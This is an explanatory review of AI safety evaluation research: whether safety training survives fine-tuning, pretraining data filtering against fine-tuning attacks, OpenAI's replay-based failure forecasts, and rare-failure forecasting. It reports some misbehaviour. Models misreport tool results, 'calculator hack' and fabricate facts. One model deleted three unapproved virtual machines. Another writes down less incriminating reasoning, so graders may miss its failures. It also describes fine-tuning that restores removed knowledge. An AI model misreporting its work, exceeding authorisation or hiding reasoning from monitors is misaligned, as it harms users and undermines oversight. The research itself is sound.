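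Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied later training of this ordinary kind and found that safety training persisted much more. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model acts through simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't specify the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, but after safety training it asked for the dose instead.

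Plaut had expected helpfulness training to destroy the safe behaviour of four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters each. But the models behaved unsafely from the start, so Plaut trained them first for safety and then for helpfulness, using preference-based optimisation on pairs of task records. For each of three random seeds, Plaut trained the models on data from 72 tasks and tested them on the other 72.

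Two other models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, graded safety and helpfulness separately on a scale from 0 to 3. Plaut used different graders for training and testing, so an agent trained on GPT-5 mini's scores was tested with Qwen 3 32B, and vice versa. An agent that had merely learned the quirks of one grader would be unlikely to score well with the other.

To measure persistence, Plaut compared three versions of each model, trained for safety only, for helpfulness only, or for safety and then helpfulness:

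persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

A persistence of 1 means that helpfulness training did no damage to safety, and 0 means that it erased the safety gain. If the safety scores were 2.4 after safety training only, 1.4 after helpfulness training only and 2.24 after both, persistence would be 0.84 / 1.0, or 84%. The measured average was also 84% at both of the training strengths that Plaut tried. Results for individual models ranged from 64% to 105%, and values above 100% are probably noise. When helpfulness training came first and safety training second, the helpfulness gains almost vanished, with persistence averaging 11% at one strength and 4% at the other.

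The study is careful, but it supports only a narrow claim. Plaut acknowledges that it covers one benchmark, one training method and four models much less capable than the best, and that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective. The choice of training pairs may also have protected the safe behaviour. The scores of the two records in a pair had to differ by at least two points. An agent that asked the user before acting typically scored 2 for helpfulness, and one that completed the task unsafely scored 3. The helpfulness data would therefore usually have left out pairs comparing the two, so the second round of training seldom penalised asking first.

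Plaut's results and those of Qi and colleagues can both be right, because the two studies used different kinds of further training. Qi and colleagues trained models mostly to bring back a forbidden ability, and judged the safeguard by the runs that succeeded. Plaut trained models for another goal and averaged the results over tasks, graders and seeds. The behaviours also differed, since asking about a missing dose is often compatible with being helpful, whereas refusing a harmful request is what an attacker wants to remove. Anthropic's test of whether its honeypot gains lasted was milder still, because the later reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness.

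Ordinary fine-tuning is still not always safe. RepNoise failed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and Hossain and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning made models more willing to help with harmful requests. A company that adapts a model needs to test the adapted version, because Plaut's 84% is an average over other training runs and may not predict the result of its own.

### Leaving the knowledge out

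The strongest recent claims of durability concern models that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology related to biological threats out of the pretraining data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining data. The models did about as well on unrelated subjects as one trained on unfiltered data.

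O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid one of those other safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

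Four runs, two of them with LoRA, are still a small sample by the standard that Qi and colleagues set, and the published curves show the mean and the spread instead of the worst run. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks would probably recover more and that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Someone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to make and cover only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

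An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of training it back into the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. This stopped working when they combined filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. But no combination of safeguards they tested withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage.

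Later studies of other models support filtering but make its advantage less certain. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared it with RMU, a leading method for suppressing knowledge after pretraining. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering, the method in *Deep Ignorance*, took only 1.5 times as much. The two studies used different models and measures of recovery, so their results don't directly conflict, but the tenfold advantage may not hold in other settings.

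*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, with up to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the viral proteins excluded from pretraining restored the lost ability almost completely, although larger models required more computing. Filtering therefore delays an attacker, which is of some use if the attacker's budget is small.

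Filtering training data may sometimes fail to remove the knowledge it targets. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo2-7B, a model of DNA sequences whose developers had filtered its training data. A simple statistical model could still predict the virulence of influenza viruses from Evo2's internal activity, 77% better than from the activity of a general language model. Evo2 may have learned the relevant information from related sequences that the filter let through, or from general patterns in biology that no filter could remove without ruining the model.

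*DETER* (November 2026) reported going a step further by actively suppressing the unwanted subject throughout pretraining. At every model size tested, this more than doubled the difficulty of fine-tuning the ability back in, compared with either filtering alone or RMU. If an attack on a filtered model takes a day, a doubling makes it two days, so the practical value depends on how hard the attack was to begin with.

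Filtering also can't replace most safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests. They tested another group's models, which had been pretrained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. A developer can leave virology papers out of the training data, but can't make a model honest about whether its code runs by removing a comparable set of documents.

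## Forecasting failure rates from real conversations: OpenAI's GPT-5 releases

Using a method it calls deployment simulation, OpenAI estimated from records of real conversations how often several models in its GPT-5 series would fail, before anyone outside the company had tried them. It then compared the estimates with what happened after release. OpenAI has these records because it runs its models on its own servers, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights usually can't see what people do with it.

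The share of replies that fail in a random sample of real conversations directly estimates the overall failure rate, because the sample contains each kind of prompt in roughly the proportion that occurs in use. A purpose-built test can't give that rate without separate data on how common each kind of prompt is.

### How the replay works

Williams and colleagues divide the method into five steps.

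1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close to the real product as they can make them.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. They fix the list of categories and the grader's instructions, then count how often each category occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
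5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, for example, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2, since OpenAI never released a GPT-5.3 Thinking. The new model wrote only one reply in each, so the replay can't show how users would have reacted to it. Long conversations also contain earlier replies that the new model might not have written. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates. That is reassuring about average rates, but it doesn't rule out larger errors in the long conversations where safeguards tend to weaken.

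The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All were with the "Thinking" versions of these models, which reason before they answer. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies in 20 categories. Eleven cover forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment and help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results or claiming to be working in the background.

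Williams and colleagues left out conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's own staff, the programming agent Codex and the API, which other companies use to build the model into their products. They also left out conversations with file attachments, Temporary Chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts apply only to the remaining conversations, and the excluded ones may well differ. For example, someone with illegal plans has a reason to prefer a Temporary Chat, and companies that use the API write their own system prompts.

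The forecast and the outcome also depend on the same graders. If a grader misses half of all failures, it will probably do so both before and after release. The forecast could then match the measured rate exactly even though the true rate was twice as high. The study therefore tests how well OpenAI can predict the failure rate its graders find, which may differ from the true rate.

### Tests built from past failures

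OpenAI already had a test made from real conversations, which it at first called Production Benchmarks. In August 2025, OpenAI described these conversations as "representative of production data". By March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) called them "representative of challenging examples from production data", under the heading Challenging Prompts. GPT-5.4 gave a forbidden answer to 21.0% of the challenging harassment prompts, but in real use the graders found harassment in only 63.4 of every 100,000 replies, a rate about 330 times lower. The rate in real use was about 60 times lower for sexual content and over 1,200 times lower for graphic violence, so no single factor converts test rates into rates in real use.

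The prompts were chosen because earlier models failed on them, which favours the newer model. In an extreme case, again with invented numbers, two models each fail on 1,000 of 100,000 prompts, with no overlap. Both have a failure rate of 1%, but a test built from the older model's failures would show the failure rate falling from 100% to 0%.

A test like this measures how many of the older model's failures the newer model repeats. It contains none of the prompts that the older model handled well, so it can't detect new failures on them. If the newer model had failed on 2,000 other prompts instead of 1,000, its true failure rate would have doubled, but the test would still have shown 0%. If the developer had built the test from the newer model's failures, the older model would have looked perfect.

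This argument is about such tests in general, and Williams and colleagues did not measure how much the effect distorts OpenAI's results. Other factors clearly influence those results too, because failures on the Challenging Prompts rose in eight of nine categories from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, whereas choosing prompts by past failure should usually make the newer model look better.

The effect is easier to see in the jailbreak test that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. Attacker models wrote the prompts and were instructed to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI describes the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as "expected". Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. This guards against Astra having been trained on similar prompts, but Astra still has an advantage because the prompts were designed to defeat its predecessors.

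Grading mistakes can also distort results on hard prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers to 86.8% of the hate prompts, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

### Predicting whether a problem will grow or shrink

Williams and colleagues first compared how well the two methods predicted whether a kind of failure would become more or less common. They could do this for nine categories of forbidden content at each of three releases. The table shows four of the 27 cases. Rates for real use and for the replays are per 100,000 replies.

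| Category and release | Real use | Replays | Failures on Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0.1 to 2.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0% to 0% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 to 19.7 | 26.1 to 14.3 | 1.8% to 4.1% |
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 38.0 to 17.8 | 37.9 to 27.6 | 15.9% to 2.1% |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 to 88.7 | 56.2 to 37.8 | 6.6% to 3.9% |

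The Challenging Prompts did not predict the rise in extremist content. For violent wrongdoing, meaning help with violent crime, they predicted a change in the wrong direction. They correctly predicted that hateful content would fall, but overestimated the drop at 87%, when it was actually 53%. Both methods predicted less sexual content from GPT-5.2, but users got considerably more.

In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these (92%). The Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%), all of which the replays also predicted correctly.

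Extremism accounted for three of those five cases, one for each release. No model up to GPT-5.4 failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test result was a tie each time, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a wrong prediction. The prompt set may be too small to detect any difference. The extremism scores OpenAI has published for later models are consistent with a set of about 53 prompts, and 53 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to nearly 7%. A test of that size could hardly detect a change of a few cases per 100,000.

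The replays' correct predictions for extremism also rest on very few flagged replies. If each replay covered about 200,000 conversations, rates of 0.7 and 1.3 per 100,000 correspond to about one and two flagged replies, after subtracting the half case that a statistical correction adds to each count. The other two extremism predictions also depend on a difference of about one reply.

When extremism is excluded, the replays were right about nine of the ten large changes and the Challenging Prompts about seven. When small changes are included as well, the replays were right about 17 of 24 and the Challenging Prompts about 16. The evidence still favours the replays for large changes, but by a much smaller margin than 92% to 54%.

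For GPT-5.2, the replays predicted that failure rates would fall in all nine categories. Rates fell in six, rose for violent wrongdoing and sexual content, and hardly changed for graphic violence. The three errors were all in the same direction, which suggests a common cause, such as a difference between the replays and the real product, but three cases aren't enough to establish one.

The replays can also forecast failure rates in categories that the Challenging Prompts don't cover, including dishonesty. Across all tracked categories, they correctly predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time. OpenAI had no established hard test for many of these behaviours, and with replays it needs only a grader to measure them, without a new set of prompts.

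### The comparison with last release's rate

A developer can also forecast without running the new model, by assuming that each failure will be as common as it was with the previous release. Before seeing the outcomes for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that the replays would do better than this method. The replays were closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories, but they did not do better overall because their average score was slightly worse.

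The table shows six of the categories, again per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

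The rate of "lying about tools", which means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result, more than tripled. The replays predicted the new rate almost exactly, which no forecast based on the previous release could have done. But they wrongly predicted that the rates of harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking would fall, when all three rose.

The average score depends heavily on the common failures. Suppose graders flag K of N real replies and the forecast rate was p. The score, called the negative log-likelihood, measures how surprising that result would be if the forecast were right:

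score = −[K·log p + (N − K)·log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. Underestimating fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 added about 40 times as much to the score as underestimating extremism by a factor of 3.5, because fabricated facts are much more common. Losses on fabricated facts and gains on lying about tools nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Williams and colleagues say this score gives proportional errors less weight than they would like, but they chose it because it suits a statistical test.

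They point out that the replays did better where it matters more, in categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays forecast the new rate more accurately than the old rate did in 8 of those 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. Part of this difference is built into the comparison, because using the old rate as a forecast assumes no change, which is far off when the rate changes a lot and close when it doesn't. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much. Still, the replays predicted the rise in lying about tools, which a forecast of no change could never do.

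OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary of the research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. Over three releases, forecasts and outcomes were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). This correlation is limited evidence of accuracy because the categories differ enormously in frequency. In GPT-5.4, fabricated facts are some 70 times as common as extremism, so even a poor forecast would usually rank the two correctly.

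Williams and colleagues also converted the Challenging Prompts results into forecasts of real rates. For each category, they fitted a line through the results of the three earlier models, on logarithmic scales, and used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. The forecasts from replays were closer to the real rates in six of nine categories. The converted forecast was far too low for non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the challenging prompts in that category, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the replays had given 12.0.

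### Where the errors came from

Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something, first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues know of no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during these releases. Their automated audit found the behaviour when they ran it on a replay of GPT-5.1, so the method would have revealed it before release. They consider this only limited evidence that the audit works, because it is a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

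For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate of calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. It implied a fall of about 85%, but the rate tripled. A developer relying on that forecast might have stopped working on the problem.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, those that people had held with GPT-5.2 and those that people later held with GPT-5.4 itself. The second replay uses the right conversations, so any difference from real use must come from the replay environment or from chance. The overall error is the product of two ratios:

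forecast / real rate = (replay on GPT-5.2's conversations / replay on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay on GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate)

The first ratio is the error from using old conversations, and the second is the error from the environment. The two errors can offset each other. If old conversations halve the estimate and the environment doubles it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

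The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone must have lowered the estimate for calculator hacking at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the software that serves real users, which they say they have since fixed. If they are right, most of the largest errors are avoidable. Errors caused by people using GPT-5.4 in unpredictable ways would be much harder to avoid.

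Changes in use still affect misbehaviour rates. These rates typically varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, although the largest changes came with new models. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

The same variation affects the outcomes. The study measured GPT-5.4 from day 7 to day 21 after release, so its "real rate" covers one fortnight in March 2026, and a forecast that was accurate for that period could have been wrong for the following fortnight.

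### The history of the preregistration

Preregistration means publishing predictions and analysis methods before seeing the outcomes, so that researchers can't adjust either to fit them. Williams and colleagues deserve credit for preregistering their GPT-5.4 forecasts and for describing in detail what happened afterwards.

The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the model's release. OpenAI's system card for the model is dated 5 March, and counting back seven days from the start of the measurement gives the same date. A difference in time zones could explain the discrepancy. After release, the researchers made the replays more realistic, which changed the forecasts, and filed a new version on 20 April. They kept the same categories, hypotheses, measurement period and statistical tests. They say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21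 April. Readers can check the filing dates in a public registry, but have to trust the researchers about when they first saw the data.

The revision made at least one forecast less accurate. In GPT-5.4's system card, OpenAI had predicted 46.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 replies (99.9534% compliance). The revised forecast was 36.5, and the real rate was 63.4.

After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the registered comparisons, both of which had favoured the replays. A programming error had made the forecasts from Challenging Prompts look worse than they were, and they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table shows how correcting these mistakes changed the results. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the replays if neither method were better.

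| Version | Replays against last release's rate | Replays against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts of 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

With the copying error, the replays scored better on average than the previous release's rates, but not significantly. Correcting the error reversed this, almost entirely because of the one miscopied number. The results therefore don't support the first hypothesis, that replays forecast better than the previous release's rates.

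The second hypothesis, that the replays beat the Challenging Prompts, is still supported at the usual threshold of 0.05. Each of the nine categories could have favoured either method, which gives 512 possible combinations, and 24 of these are at least as favourable to the replays as the real result (p ≈ 0.047). Williams and colleagues nevertheless caution against treating this as confirmation, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The audit's findings were consistent with a third hypothesis, that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above a small minimum rate.

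The shorter accounts leave out most of this history. OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered" without mentioning the revision, and reports the comparison with last release's rate only for categories that changed substantially. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the 92% and 54% figures but omits the comparison with last release's rate. It also presents the 92% as a result for the study's 20 categories, when that figure covers only the nine with Challenging Prompts.

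### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI continued to publish forecasts, but its changes to the method made them hard to check. In April 2026 it predicted that about 56 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5 would violate its harassment policy. It called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, says the simulation had changed too much since April for a fair comparison with real use. OpenAI therefore did not carry out the fifth step for its first forecasts after the GPT-5.4 study, but said it would prioritise that step in future.

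In the same card, OpenAI forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 85% below the earlier figure of 56. Nearly all of this drop must come from changes in how OpenAI measures harassment, because it found no significant difference in harassment when it replayed the same conversations with both models.

OpenAI now compares replays of the new and old models, so that errors affecting both cancel out. It also publishes how far the failure rates in the old model's replay differ from those in its real use. For GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misalignment, and some of the misalignment errors were too large to be due to chance.

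In the replays, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed significantly in two categories of forbidden content. Sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health fell by roughly 40%. On the Challenging Prompts, failures on sexual content fell slightly, while failures on gore rose from 20.0% to 29.2%. OpenAI counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many categories at once. If nothing had changed in 20 categories, about two could still show a significant difference by chance.

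OpenAI also found no calculator hacking in its replays of GPT-5.6 Sol. The old version of the simulation had produced a 21-fold underestimate, so the same finding from that version would be weak evidence. The new version may be better, but only real conversations with the released model can show whether the finding holds.

### Replaying work that involves tools

Replaying a chat requires only text, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each can change files or send messages. OpenAI can't rebuild every outside system as it was at the time, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the forecast is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses.

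They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. The model simulating the tools could consult the original task, which often contained a real response to the same command. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and it had a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the original run and the simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The result depends on the judge. In July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was both the tested model and the judge, it chose the simulated run 42% of the time.

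A realistic-looking replay could still give the wrong failure rate, so it is more useful to check whether replaying the old model reproduces its known behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the misalignment rates in the replay matched those in real work, but only just within the margin of error. The method then predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories, mainly in minor ways.

The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol showed a rise in actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when its staff began to use the model, though such actions remained rare in absolute terms. In one real case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it deleted three others without asking, possibly destroying unsaved work.

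For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The graders rely on written reasoning, and Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning, so some of the fall could come from failures that the graders no longer recognise. The replay can't distinguish this from a real improvement, because the same graders would miss the same failures after release.

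### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI don't have its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection, could take their place. Its creators gathered it in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) to people who agreed to have their anonymised chats published. Williams's team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

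Although the conversations were at least a year old, forecasts based on them were off by an average factor of only 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The forecasts from the older conversations correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not by enough to rely on for any single category.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When the graders worked without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An outside auditor could therefore make rough forecasts with only public data and ordinary access to the model.

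Williams and colleagues don't know whether WildChat would work as well for other companies' models, since all of its conversations come from ChatGPT. It also contains nothing like the long tasks people now give to agents. Other developers could replay WildChat with their own models and publish how closely the results match their real failure rates. Auditors can't do this for them, because the comparison requires the private conversations that WildChat is meant to replace.

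## Failures too rare to appear in a test: Anthropic's forecasting method

A replay of several hundred thousand real conversations can miss a failure that happens once in a million replies. A service that answers billions of messages will produce that failure thousands of times. In February 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the Mila institute and UC Berkeley proposed a way to forecast such failures from much smaller tests. They measured how likely each test prompt was to cause a failure, then used the riskiest prompts to predict failures across a far larger number of prompts.

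### What a test without failures shows

If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n trials produces no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) Zero failures in 1,000 trials therefore gives an upper limit of 0.3%, or up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. A limit of one in a million would require three million trials without a failure. The Wilson formula applied earlier to 20 runs of a honeypot gives a slightly higher limit, about 3.8/n, because it is for a two-sided interval.

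Doctors face the same problem with rare complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule of three whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero. The rule gives only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, warns that assigning frequencies by this rule can make some side effects look more common than they are. It adds that the rule applies to subgroups. If only 50 of 1,000 test prompts concern self-harm, finding no failures among them gives an upper limit of 6% for self-harm.

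The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same population as later use, and that the grader makes no mistakes. Safety tests often break all three assumptions. A test that takes ten replies to each of 100 prompts produces 1,000 replies, but if failure depends mostly on the prompt, it has tried only about 100 separate things, and the limit is closer to 3% than to 0.3%. A thousand ordinary chats provide little evidence about hostile ones. And if the grader misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to 0.6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for reviewers of medical studies, recommends asking of any zero how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part and for how long. (Some failures need time to appear, which is a separate problem from rarity.)

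### Near misses

A language model picks each token at random, using probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 999 times and harmful instructions once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A test that takes one reply per prompt records only a pass or a fail, while the elicitation probability also distinguishes a prompt the model would practically never comply with from one it would comply with once in a thousand attempts.

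Near misses can be very common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak. They first had each model choose the most likely token at every step, which gives one fixed reply per question. Then they sampled 10,000 random replies to each question.

| Model | Questions with a harmful fixed reply | Questions with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
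|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B look almost equally safe in the first column, but Qwen eventually gave a harmful reply to more than twice as many questions. A company with millions of users has to expect these rare harmful replies, because many users may ask similar questions once each, even though few would ask the same question 10,000 times.

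### How the forecast works

Suppose a developer has tested 1,000 prompts and expects users to send 100,000 of the same kind. The developer can sort the test prompts by elicitation probability and find the cutoffs for the top 1% and the top 0.1%. The highest probability among the 100,000 prompts will be somewhere near the cutoff for the top 0.001%, which 1,000 prompts are too few to measure directly.

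Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The inner logarithm turns tiny probabilities into manageable numbers. For p = one in a million, −log p is 13.8, and for one in 10,000 it is 9.2. The outer logarithm makes the highest scores fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n, where n means that the score marks the top 1/n of prompts:

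score of the top 1/n = c + d·log n

The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger n. Any score on the extended line converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

In terms of the original probabilities, a straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. In an invented example, the top 1% of prompts reach one in a million and the top 0.1% reach one in 10,000. With logarithms to base 10, −log p falls from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third per tenfold increase. (The base makes no difference to the proportion.)

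| Prompts | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 6 | 0.0001% |
| Top 0.1% | 4 | 0.01% |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 2.67 | about 0.2% |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1.7% |

Sampling one reply to each of these 1,000 prompts would almost certainly reveal no failures. Yet the forecast implies that about one prompt in 100,000 will get a harmful reply roughly once in 60 attempts.

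The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the share of prompts scoring above a given level falls by a constant factor with each equal increase in that level, which produces the line. Jones and colleagues give only a loose argument for expecting this pattern over the other two. They suggest that trying more prompts resembles doing more pretraining, where the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls steadily with the logarithm of the computing used. The main evidence for the method is therefore the accuracy of its forecasts.

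The same line can answer three different questions. One is how dangerous the worst prompt will be. Another is what share of prompts will cause the failure more often than some threshold, say half the time. The last is how likely at least one failure is if each prompt gets a single reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to cause one. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, at least one failure will occur about 63% of the time.

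### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to forecast whether models would reveal how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. For every prompt, the researchers used the tested model's token probabilities to calculate how likely it was to reply with one particular harmful sentence, which took a single pass and did not require generating any replies.

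They then used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues consider low forecasts the more dangerous error because they give developers a false sense of safety.

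The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of nearly 50, averaged on a logarithmic scale. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that such an error has little practical effect. Mistaking one in a trillion for one in a billion matters much less than mistaking one in 10,000 for one in ten, though both are errors by a factor of 1,000. Using 1,000 test prompts instead of 100 reduced the average error from a factor of about 100 to about 22.

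The method did better at forecasting how common bad prompts would be. The researchers gave the model the beginning of the harmful sentence and measured the probability of its key word. They forecast the share of prompts that would push this probability above thresholds from 10% to 90%, using only tests in which that share was too small to measure. The forecasts were off by an average factor of six or seven. Forecasts from the bell curve were off by a factor of 2,000 or more, because a moderate error in the extreme scores produces an enormous error in the share of prompts above a threshold.

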